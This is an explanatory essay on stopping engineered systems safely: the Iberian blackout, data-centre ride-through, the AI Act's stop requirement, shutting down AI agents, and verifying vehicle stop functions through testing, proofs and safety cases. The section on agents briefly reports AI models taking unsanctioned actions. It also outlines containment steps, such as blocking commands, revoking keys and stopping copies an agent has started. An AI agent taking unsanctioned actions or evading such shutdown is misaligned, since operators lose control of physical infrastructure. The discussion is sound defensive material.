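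Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between equipment and its electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it and lower the voltage, as can coils called shunt reactors. According to EPRI (2025), a US research institute for the power industry, regional solar generation leaves Spain's 400 kV lines very lightly loaded.

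The table combines the sequence in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises that report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power oscillates across the grid in two episodes. Operators damp the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points. Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. |
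| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips because of high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnects in several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
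| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects. |

The three main trips removed 2,010 MW, more than four-fifths of it in about two seconds. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the load connected to the grid in each country.

Each plant that disconnected had also been absorbing reactive power, so losing it raised the voltage for the rest. Suppose ten plants trip at 1 kV intervals from 436 kV to 445 kV, and each trip raises the voltage by 1.5 kV. If the voltage reaches 436 kV, the first trip raises it to 437.5 kV, which trips the second plant, and all ten soon disconnect. If each trip raised the voltage by only 0.5 kV, only the first plant would disconnect.

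Most renewable plants in Spain made this worse even before they tripped. They ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output. If plants absorb 20 Mvar of reactive power for every 100 MW of output, a 500 MW reduction removes 100 Mvar of absorption, whatever the voltage. EPRI notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used this capability. Some conventional generators also absorbed less than they should have.

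At 12:32, about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had to switch in the rest by hand and ran out of time. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage. Automatic switches could have reacted much sooner, and the panel recommends installing them.

#### Protecting the plant or the grid

High voltage can damage insulation and electronics, so a plant has good reason to disconnect when it occurs. But some Spanish plants tripped below the limits in the rules, and some tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Even correct settings left almost no margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV and required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Elsewhere in Europe, the normal limit is 420 kV.

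In Stolte and colleagues' notation, each plant that disconnected safely had *o*(*f*) = 0 because it had stopped functioning without causing harm, but the same trips led to *o*(*f*) = −1 for the grid as a whole.

Spain and Portugal also had emergency plans that disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls, which normally means that plants are generating too little power. Power Magazine reports that the plans worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because it reduces the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. According to the panel's simulations, adding heavy rotating generators would not have kept Spain synchronized with the European grid either, because the plants disconnected too quickly.

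Restarting took far longer than stopping. Portugal's grid was back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m. Several attempts to restart areas from local power plants failed, and those areas had to wait for power from their neighbours. A blackout is therefore a poor safe state, even if it leaves most of the equipment undamaged.

The panel recommends that plants control voltage actively, that Spain adopt the 420 kV limit and that grid operators check plants' protection settings. These changes seem well matched to the causes, but they are voluntary. Grid operators also need better data. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel struggled to get good data from several Spanish generating companies and local grid operators, and that small rooftop solar systems were largely invisible to the people running the grid.

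### Data centres that disconnect together

Large customers can disconnect together too. On 10 July 2024, a faulty surge arrester on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia caused six short circuits in 82 seconds, as automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, found that the relays and breakers cleared each fault quickly, in 42 to 66 ms. Even so, data centres drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid.

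The data centres' own protection had disconnected the load. A typical data centre backup power system counts voltage dips, and after three within a minute it switches the computers to batteries and generators until someone switches them back. This protects the computers well, but for the grid it was as if a city had switched off. To keep the voltage from rising too far, operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting it. Losing a load several times larger might have raised frequency and voltage enough to trip power plants.

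The remedy is a ride-through rule, which specifies the depth and duration of the voltage dips a customer must tolerate without disconnecting. Power plants have had such rules for years. A rule for data centres must require them to stay connected for at least as long as relays and breakers take to clear a fault. It must also cover repeated dips, because a data centre that tolerates any single 150 ms dip could still disconnect after the third.

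NERC issued recommendations on large loads in 2025, and the Texas grid operator ERCOT proposed ride-through requirements for large electronic loads. A 2025 Texas law also requires many new large customers to have equipment that can cut their consumption in a grid emergency. Together, the two requirements would keep a data centre connected through a brief fault it could survive and disconnect it when the grid operator has planned for it.

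### Where operators use AI

AI already helps run grids and plants, mostly on timescales of minutes or longer. Britain's grid operator uses solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit group whose neural networks analyse satellite images. Tesla's Autobidder software determines when grid batteries charge and discharge, based partly on price forecasts. In 2019, developers installed a prototype in a control centre in Jiangsu, China. It used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to suggest voltage settings every few minutes.

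Some AI systems control equipment directly. In 2022, Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning software ran a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant's owner later adopted it permanently. In 2018, Google described an AI that adjusts cooling in its data centres every five minutes. In an arrangement similar to the Simplex architecture, a local control system checks each of the AI's instructions against limits set by the operators, and takes over if the AI fails or the operators switch it off.

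Security software can also respond to cyberattacks by blocking connections. If it wrongly blocks an office laptop, someone loses an hour's work, but in a substation the same mistake could cut off the operator's view of a breaker or block a trip signal. Companies such as Darktrace therefore let industrial customers require human approval before the software acts. Waiting for approval delays the response, but a relay can still clear faults in the meantime if it doesn't depend on the network under attack.

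In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to check whether they need AI, keep people responsible for decisions, and keep a way to return to conventional or manual control. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions.

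This advice fits most of the deployments above. A bad solar forecast costs money and uses up reserves, but operators usually have more time to correct it than a wrong trip, which takes effect at once. The Iberian blackout complicates the advice on human decisions, because people switched the reactors too slowly. A simple automatic voltage controller could have done that job without AI.

### The AI Act's stop requirement

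Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article does not define this state, so providers have to work out what counts as safe for each use.

Stopping a voltage-control AI by freezing every setting might be safe when the grid is stable, but at 12:32 on the day of the blackout it would have left the voltage rising. A better stop would hand control to a conventional controller that keeps regulating the voltage. The provider would have to test that handover while the voltage is changing quickly. The stop button should not disconnect the equipment that the AI controls.

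The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, or in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. A relay with fixed rules is not AI under the Act, and a solar forecast used only for trading is unlikely to be a safety component. The Act's preamble also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Article 14 may therefore not apply to AI that can isolate a substation's computers during an attack, even though stopping that AI safely matters just as much.

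The requirement was due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machines and lifts that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A grid operator that installs an AI system in 2027 may therefore run it for years without a legal duty under Article 14, though other rules may still apply.

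### Stopping software agents

Stopping is harder when the AI is an agent, a program that plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out. An agent with access to a control system can command a breaker to open, which takes less than a tenth of a second. If someone shuts the agent down a second later, the breaker stays open.

An opinion piece in Gulf News describes an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so staff have to find out whether it is pending, complete or can still be stopped. Similarly, halting further changes to customer records does not undo the earlier ones.

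In infrastructure, an agent's commands can have physical effects even after the agent is shut down. Suppose an agent schedules 200 batteries of 5 MW each to discharge at 18:00, and a suspicious operator shuts the agent down at 17:59. At 18:00 the batteries still deliver 1,000 MW, because each has stored its own schedule. If the operator then cancels all the schedules at once, the grid loses 1,000 MW, about half the total lost in the three main Spanish trips.

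A safer procedure would have several steps:

1. Block the agent's commands at a gateway it cannot change, and withdraw its passwords and access keys.
2. Stop the agent and any copies or other agents it has started.
3. List the commands that devices have already received, and cancel those that have not yet taken effect.
4. Return devices to local control gradually, so that they don't all change output together.
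5. Check the state of the equipment itself before restarting anything, since the agent's own records may be wrong.

Designers can make the third step easier by giving each command an expiry time. A battery might follow an instruction for five minutes, then return to its local default unless the instruction is renewed. This works like a watchdog timer and protects against a lost connection. But if the commands to all 200 batteries expire in the same second, the batteries will create the jump the operator wanted to avoid, so designers need to stagger the expiry times or the changes in output.

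The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to CIR Magazine, the NCSC recommends that organisations keep an emergency shutdown with which they can rapidly "pull the plug". Gulf News reports that, according to the NCSC, stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and organisations may also need to restrict its network access and break its connection to the computers running the underlying model.

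That advice is sound for containing an agent, but following it does not undo commands that have already left the network. Restricting what the agent can do limits the number of such commands. The NCSC also recommends tightly controlled access and sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it.

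Earlier guidance questions whether some tasks need an agent at all. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), published jointly with agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and the UK, covers the security of agents based on large language models. The copy published by ASD's ACSC, the Australian agency, suggests that organisations also consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including eliminating low-value processes. For example, a timer is enough for a battery that charges at noon and discharges at six.

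How quickly someone must stop an agent depends on what it controls. Gulf News describes an OpenAI rule that staff should pause any activity that triggers its most severe monitoring alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The rule is sensible in making staff pause the activity when they are unsure, but 30 minutes can be too long on a power grid. In Spain, only 84 seconds passed between the start of the voltage rise and the loss of the last link to France. An agent that can change voltage or switch breakers therefore needs fixed limits in the equipment it controls, such as a maximum change in output per minute, that hold even if nobody notices the alert.

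## How a stop function is verified

A stop function acts only when something goes wrong, so normal operation doesn't reveal whether it still works. This is true of an emergency stop button, a car's manoeuvre to the hard shoulder, and a limit that protects the grid when an AI agent tries to change a battery's output too fast. Engineers therefore set a target for how rarely such a function may fail, then look for evidence that it meets the target.

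### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades these targets in four safety integrity levels (SIL), ISO 26262 in four automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), and ISO 13849, which covers machine control systems, in five performance levels (PL).

| Standard | Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
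| IEC 61508 | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| ISO 13849 | PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | no target |
| ISO 13849 | PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | no target |
| ISO 13849 | PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | no target |
| ISO 13849 | PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | no target |
| ISO 13849 | PL e | below 10⁻⁷ | no target |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL A | no target | no target |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL B | below 10⁻⁷ (recommended) | no target |
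| ISO 26262 | ASIL C | below 10⁻⁷ | no target |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ | no target |

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The figures mainly cover random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. For software, the standards instead prescribe development and checking methods, which are stricter at higher safety levels. None of the figures covers a neural network that fails to detect a motorcyclist while all its hardware works.

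The scales do not map one to one. SIL 1 spans both PL b and PL c, and no SIL matches PL a. The ASIL D figure lies on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The standards also have different rules for choosing the level. ISO 26262, for example, sets a lower level if the driver could easily control the car after the failure, a criterion that has no counterpart for a refinery valve. A controller that meets SIL 3 in a chemical plant therefore needs a new assessment before it can control a car's brakes.

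IEC 61508 has two columns of targets because some functions operate constantly and others are rarely needed. Power steering works all the time, so its failure is immediately dangerous and the relevant measure is its failure rate per hour. A reactor's shut-off valve may not be needed for years. For functions needed no more than once a year, the standard uses the probability that the function fails when needed.

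The same part can rate differently under the two measures. The backup brake unit in the earlier example failed once in 100,000 hours on average, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, which just misses even SIL 1. But if the car tests the unit every 500 hours, the chance that it is already broken when needed averages one in 400, which is within the SIL 2 range. A supplier who advertises a SIL 2 brake should therefore say which measure applies and how often the car has to test the brake.

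The hourly rate of failed stops equals the chance that a stop fails multiplied by how often the car needs to stop. If a car needs a shoulder stop once every 10,000 hours, and one stop in 10,000 fails, a failed stop happens once every 100 million hours on average. A car whose oversensitive monitor triggers ten times as many stops will have ten times as many failed ones, even though its stop function is just as reliable.

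### What testing alone can prove

The most direct evidence comes from making the car stop many times. If each stop fails with probability *p*, and the stops are independent, the chance that all *N* stops succeed is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After *N* stops without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*N*, the same bound that applied to a person detector's hours of operation.

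Showing that a stop fails less than once in 10,000 attempts thus takes about 30,000 stops without a failure. If one stop fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*N*, and the testers need about 47,000 stops in total. After only twelve stops without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as 22%.

A manufacturer could carry out 30,000 stops on a test track in about a month, using ten cars for eight hours a day at five minutes per stop. But the stops would all take place on the same track, probably with the same few faults, and would provide little evidence of how the car stops on a wet motorway with a lorry in the way. Stops in real traffic are more varied but much rarer. If each car needs one every 10,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis driving ten hours a day would make one such stop a day and take 82 years to reach 30,000.

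Counting deaths takes even more driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) puts the US average at about one death per 74 million miles, while robotaxi companies then claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. By the 3/*N* rule, a company would need about 220 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse than that average. Waymo has since driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, so distance is becoming less of an obstacle, but it's harder to say which of those miles still count as evidence.

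#### Updates and new cities

Suppose a manufacturer collects its 30,000 clean stops over 30 software versions, with 1,000 stops each. If each update could have changed how the car stops, only the last 1,000 stops count, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% instead of 0.01%. Developers can still count some of the older stops if they show that an update didn't change the relevant code. This is hard for a neural network, because retraining can change all of its internal values.

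A Dutch presentation from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, proposes regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's internal processes, including how it controls changes, so that model updates would not need a new approval. This would avoid much repeated testing. But documenting a change well does not show that the retrained network still recognises a hard shoulder, so the manufacturer would still need to repeat at least some of the stopping tests.

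Moving to a new city also weakens the evidence. Suppose the old city had no tunnels, but 2% of stops in the new one begin in tunnels without a shoulder. If the function fails in every tunnel, it fails in 2% of all stops, which is 200 times the target, and the earlier tests could not have revealed this. Comparisons with human drivers don't transfer easily either, because death rates vary with the type of road. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

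They also warn that one cause, such as a faulty update or a large power cut, can affect hundreds of automated cars at once, which undermines any forecast that treats failures as independent. The San Francisco blackout stalled Waymo's cars at once the following year. A thousand successful stops on an ordinary day are almost no evidence of what will happen when a server that all the cars depend on goes down.

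### Breaking things on purpose

Waiting for faults to occur takes too long, so engineers cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. They can do this in a simulator, on a test bench with real electronics, or in a complete car. Tests of a stop on the hard shoulder might include the following.

| What the tester breaks | What the car should do | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
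| Unplugs a forward camera | Detect the loss and begin its fallback | Time from fault to detection |
| Delays all brake commands by 200 ms | Switch to the second brake unit | Longest period without braking |
| Changes one bit in the steering controller's memory | Correct the error or shut that controller down | How far the car drifts sideways |
| Cuts one of two power supplies during a lane change | Finish the manoeuvre on the other supply | Where and how the car stops |

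The measured times must fit within the fault-tolerant time interval. The tests also show how many faults the car detects. If it detects all 300 injected faults, the 3/*N* rule gives 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of faults of the same kinds.

The difficulty is choosing which faults to inject and when. A machine with twenty possible faults has 190 pairs of them, and injecting each pair at 100 different moments takes 19,000 runs. A simulator can manage that, but not every combination of the twenty faults, of which there are more than a million. Timing matters because most faults are harmless at most moments. A corrupted speed reading hardly matters on an empty road, but it could be fatal when the car ahead brakes.

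*ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that predicts which faults, at which moments, would leave a car with less clear road than it needs to stop. The predictions come from a statistical model of how errors spread through the driving software. In tests on software from NVIDIA and Baidu, the tool found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, whereas several weeks of random fault injection found none.

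The software has changed a great deal since then, and the study used simulated driving, so the number 561 is weak evidence about today's cars. Still, without the tool, a team could have used those weeks of random tests to argue that its car tolerates faults well. A fault-injection report should therefore explain how the testers chose the faults and when they injected them, as well as how many the car survived.

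### Simulation and track tests

Simulators can also vary the traffic and the road. If a team tests ten values for each of five features of a shoulder stop, such as the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle behind, there are 100,000 combinations, many of them too dangerous to try with real people.

The results are only as accurate as the simulator. Suppose it assumes the car can brake at 4 m/s² on the shoulder, but gravel reduces this to 3 m/s². From 20 m/s, the simulated car stops after 50 m, while a real one needs 67 m. If a broken-down van is 60 m ahead, the real car hits it at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). All 100,000 runs share the error, so adding more would not help. Errors in simulated sensors are harder to find, because the simulator would have to reproduce exactly how a raindrop on the lens causes the network to make errors.

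To check the simulator, engineers repeat a sample of the simulated stops with a real car and compare the results. Agreement on dry asphalt at 20 m/s is evidence that the simulator is accurate for similar stops, but not for stops on snow. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a June 2026 amendment to the UN global technical regulation (GTR) requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

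Track tests use real brakes and tyres, but they take time, so a manufacturer can run only a few for an approval. ISO 23793-1 has no test for the shoulder stop, so the manufacturer must design its own. Ten successes would show only that the failure probability is below about 26%. Track tests are better for checking the simulator and catching gross mistakes, such as two brake units that share a fuse, than for measuring how often a rare failure occurs.

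### Proof by reachability

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases. Reachability analysis, for example, calculates every position that each vehicle could reach within a certain time. If the car's planned path never overlaps with the positions other vehicles could occupy at the same moment, the manoeuvre cannot lead to a collision, provided the assumptions hold.

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s in the slow lane and needs 5 seconds to move onto the hard shoulder. A van is 60 m behind it in the same lane, travelling at 25 m/s. The analysis assumes that the van accelerates by at most 2 m/s², brakes by at most 8 m/s² and never exceeds 30 m/s.

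1. If the van brakes as hard as possible, it stops after 39 m.
2. If it accelerates as much as possible, it reaches 30 m/s after 2.5 seconds and has covered 144 m after 5 seconds.
3. Anything else the driver does leaves the van somewhere between these two points.
4. The car covers 100 m in the same time, so its rear ends up 160 m from where the van started.

The car will have left the lane before the van can reach it, with at least 16 m still between them. Simulating van drivers, however many, could not show this with the same certainty. For vehicles that turn and skid, the exact set of reachable positions is usually too complicated to calculate, so the software calculates a somewhat larger set that contains it. Using the larger set may make a safe manoeuvre look unsafe, but not the reverse.

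The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the van is speeding at 33 m/s, it covers 165 m and hits the car. The proof also assumes that the sensors have detected every relevant vehicle. Engineers can partly relax this assumption by having the car treat every area its sensors cannot see as if it contained a vehicle. The car then has to drive more cautiously, and the proof still fails if the network misses a motorcycle in plain view.

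*Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to run such an analysis while the car is driving. The software checks each planned movement and keeps a verified fallback ready in case the next plan fails the check. In city scenarios recorded in real traffic, the car carried out only safe movements, even when its planner was unaware of other road users. The method guarantees that the car will not cause an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. This guarantee is close to the aim of RSS and, like RSS, is weaker when other drivers break the rules.

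### A safety case for a road-shoulder stop

Each of these methods leaves gaps that the others may fill. A safety case combines their results into one argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A short safety case for the shoulder stop might begin with this claim: "If a forward sensor fails on a mapped motorway, the car stops on the shoulder, or in its lane if it cannot reach the shoulder, without unreasonable risk."

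The argument is that the claim holds if the car succeeds at each of five tasks. Success at each task is a smaller claim with its own evidence. The figures in the table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the failure in time | 1,000 injected faults, all detected within 100 ms | Dirt may dim a sensor too slowly to trigger the monitor |
| It recognises a usable shoulder | 20,000 recorded shoulders that people have checked | A person may be standing in front of a parked van |
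| It reaches the shoulder without a collision | Reachability analysis, 100,000 simulated stops and 200 track tests | The side sensors may miss a motorcyclist |
| It can brake and steer until it stops | Hardware failure rates and tests with one unit disabled | Water in a shared connector may disable both units |
| It stops in its lane if it cannot reach the shoulder | Simulations with blocked shoulders | Drivers behind may react more slowly than the simulated ones |

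The third claim appears to have the best support, but it has the most serious weakness. The reachability analysis assumes the sensors have detected every nearby vehicle. The simulated stops may assume the same, and the track tests probably include few motorcycles. All three could therefore be wrong if the sensors miss a motorcycle. The team could test this by running the side sensors' software on recordings of 3,000 passing motorcycles. If it detected every one, its miss rate for similar motorcycles would probably be below 0.1%. If that isn't good enough, the team needs a second, independent detector.

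The doubts that nobody has written down are more dangerous. In the Cruise crash, the car pulled over much as its designers had intended. A table like this one would have helped only if someone had asked whether a person could be under the car.

#### UL 4600 and SACE

UL 4600 helps teams find such omissions. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) explains that the standard suggests hundreds of possible faults and hazards, along with strategies for evaluating them and reducing the risk. The list cannot contain every hazard, but it keeps a new team from overlooking those that others have already found. The standard calls for the manufacturer to argue that no unreasonable risk remains and for an independent assessment of that argument. It sets no pass mark for braking distances or failure rates.

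York's SACE guidance focuses on how to structure the argument. It starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then splits this into two claims, one about operation within the conditions its designers defined and one about operation outside them. The failed sensor in the example falls mainly under the first claim, and a sudden snowstorm that the car was not designed for falls under the second. For the second claim, developers must show that the car recognises when it is reaching the limits of those conditions, handles the transition out of them, and has a suitable strategy for minimising risk once outside.

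The guidance also marks points where the argument depends on something that needs its own justification, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. The team needs to show that the car handles every scenario on the list, and it needs a reason to believe that the list is complete enough. The Cruise software's designers lacked such a reason. Version 1.1, which Hawkins and colleagues published in July 2026, mainly revises the stage for verifying the finished system.

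SACE breaks the design down level by level. Each safety requirement needs direct evidence, or more detailed requirements at the next level down that together satisfy it, or both. This works well if one part of the software finds the lane and another plans the path. Some newer cars use a single "end-to-end" AI model for the whole task, which leaves much less to break down. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group consider special requirements for such systems, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident.

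SACE covers only the work done before a system enters service, and only one system at a time. A safety case that follows it could be sound for each robotaxi in Wuhan and still leave out what happened there. SACE also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. Koopman and Widen argue that a lower total number of deaths is not enough, because a new technology can shift risk from one group to another. Stopping on the shoulder might do this, since it protects the car's passengers and the traffic behind but brings a damaged car close to stranded drivers and recovery crews already there.

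### What the UN rules accept as proof

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 make the safety case the centre of approval. The law firm Sidley's summary of the draft GTR, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes four main kinds of proof:

- **Safety management.** The manufacturer must have a system for managing safety from development until after the car is in use, with periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company.
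- **Testing.** It must combine simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. Authorities assess whether the test environments are suitable and may ask for demonstrations or further tests.
- **Safety case.** It must present claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.
- **In-service monitoring and reporting.** It must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the findings to update its list of hazards.

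The requirements for driving itself are mostly qualitative. For example, the system's driving must not cause a collision, and the system must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, a May 2026 amendment added a fallback deceleration of 4 m/s², the same value as in Regulation 157, to an annex table.

The same amendment required cars to record images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. The Cruise robotaxi came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact, so such a recording would have shown most of the dragging.

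In September 2026, Britain reported that Regulation 185 contains some requirements with no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions that don't correspond to any requirement. An authority could therefore have to enforce a requirement without instructions for checking whether it is met.

#### Stops in unsafe places

One gap in the reporting duty concerns stops. In April 2026, SAE interpreted the duty as not requiring a manufacturer to report a car that reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE added that the duty also doesn't cover conflicts with other road users during the manoeuvre.

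Later drafts of the guidance do not seem to have changed this. In July, the drafters removed wording about the chosen stopping place and left for the next phase the question of stops whose location may have contributed to a collision. They also added an example of a reportable failure, in which the car does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes.

In that example, whether a stop counts as a failure depends on the manufacturer's own safety case. If the safety case says that the car stops in its lane after a certain fault, a car that stops in the fast lane after that fault has not failed, even if the shoulder beside it is empty. Other reporting duties may apply if someone then crashes into the car, but a report made after the crash comes too late to prevent it.

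The guidance went to the UN's vehicle forum in November 2026, and its drafters hope it will be adopted in March 2027. A new working group first meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December and has until January 2029 to propose changes to the rules themselves. Canada has already suggested that a car be required to select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it. An authority could then at least examine the choice of stopping place.

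The term "unreasonable risk" is also open to interpretation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. This would prevent many trivial reports, but the company doing the analysis would also decide whether its own bad stops form a pattern. A July proposal would have manufacturers report hardware failures and losses of redundancy that compromise the car's ability to drive. That would be more useful, because a failed backup brake is a clear fact that manufacturers can report to the authorities before anyone is hurt.

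Authorities could also collect measurements that reveal danger before a crash. The European Commission told the working group in October about research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of human drivers. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identified the crash about 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision about 83%. Nobody has shown that these measures work equally well for automated cars. But a record of how close other vehicles come to a stationary robotaxi would show that it had stopped in a bad place before one of them hit it.

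### Do manufacturers mark their own work?

Critics of safety cases object that the company that gains most from approval writes the argument, chooses the evidence and often defines what counts as a failure. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She recommends that they try to show it is unsafe instead.

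A safety case can miss a fatal danger even when an outside reviewer is involved. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Engineers had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years, but it missed the danger. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the company acting as independent adviser had not done its job properly.

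Defenders of safety cases reply that fixed tests with pass marks miss rare events. A stop function that fails once in 20 attempts would pass ten track tests about 60% of the time. Manufacturers also know the tests in advance and can tune their cars to pass them. For example, a car could pass both false-alarm tests in the American automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard and still brake for bridge shadows. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the draft global technical regulation's (GTR) preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements.

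The defenders are right about rare events, but their argument depends on a competent outsider examining the safety case. D'Agostino and colleagues note that independent bodies do this in the nuclear and maritime industries. Under Regulation 185, the manufacturer has to convince an approval authority before the car goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley points out that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. NHTSA is considering adding a chapter on safety cases to its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The critics' objection is therefore much stronger in the United States.

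Authorities could combine the two approaches by reading the safety case first and then designing a few tests around its weakest points, without telling the manufacturer in advance. For the shoulder stop, they might partly cover a side sensor with dirt, have a motorcycle on a remote-controlled platform overtake the car just as it starts to change lanes, and see whether the car waits.
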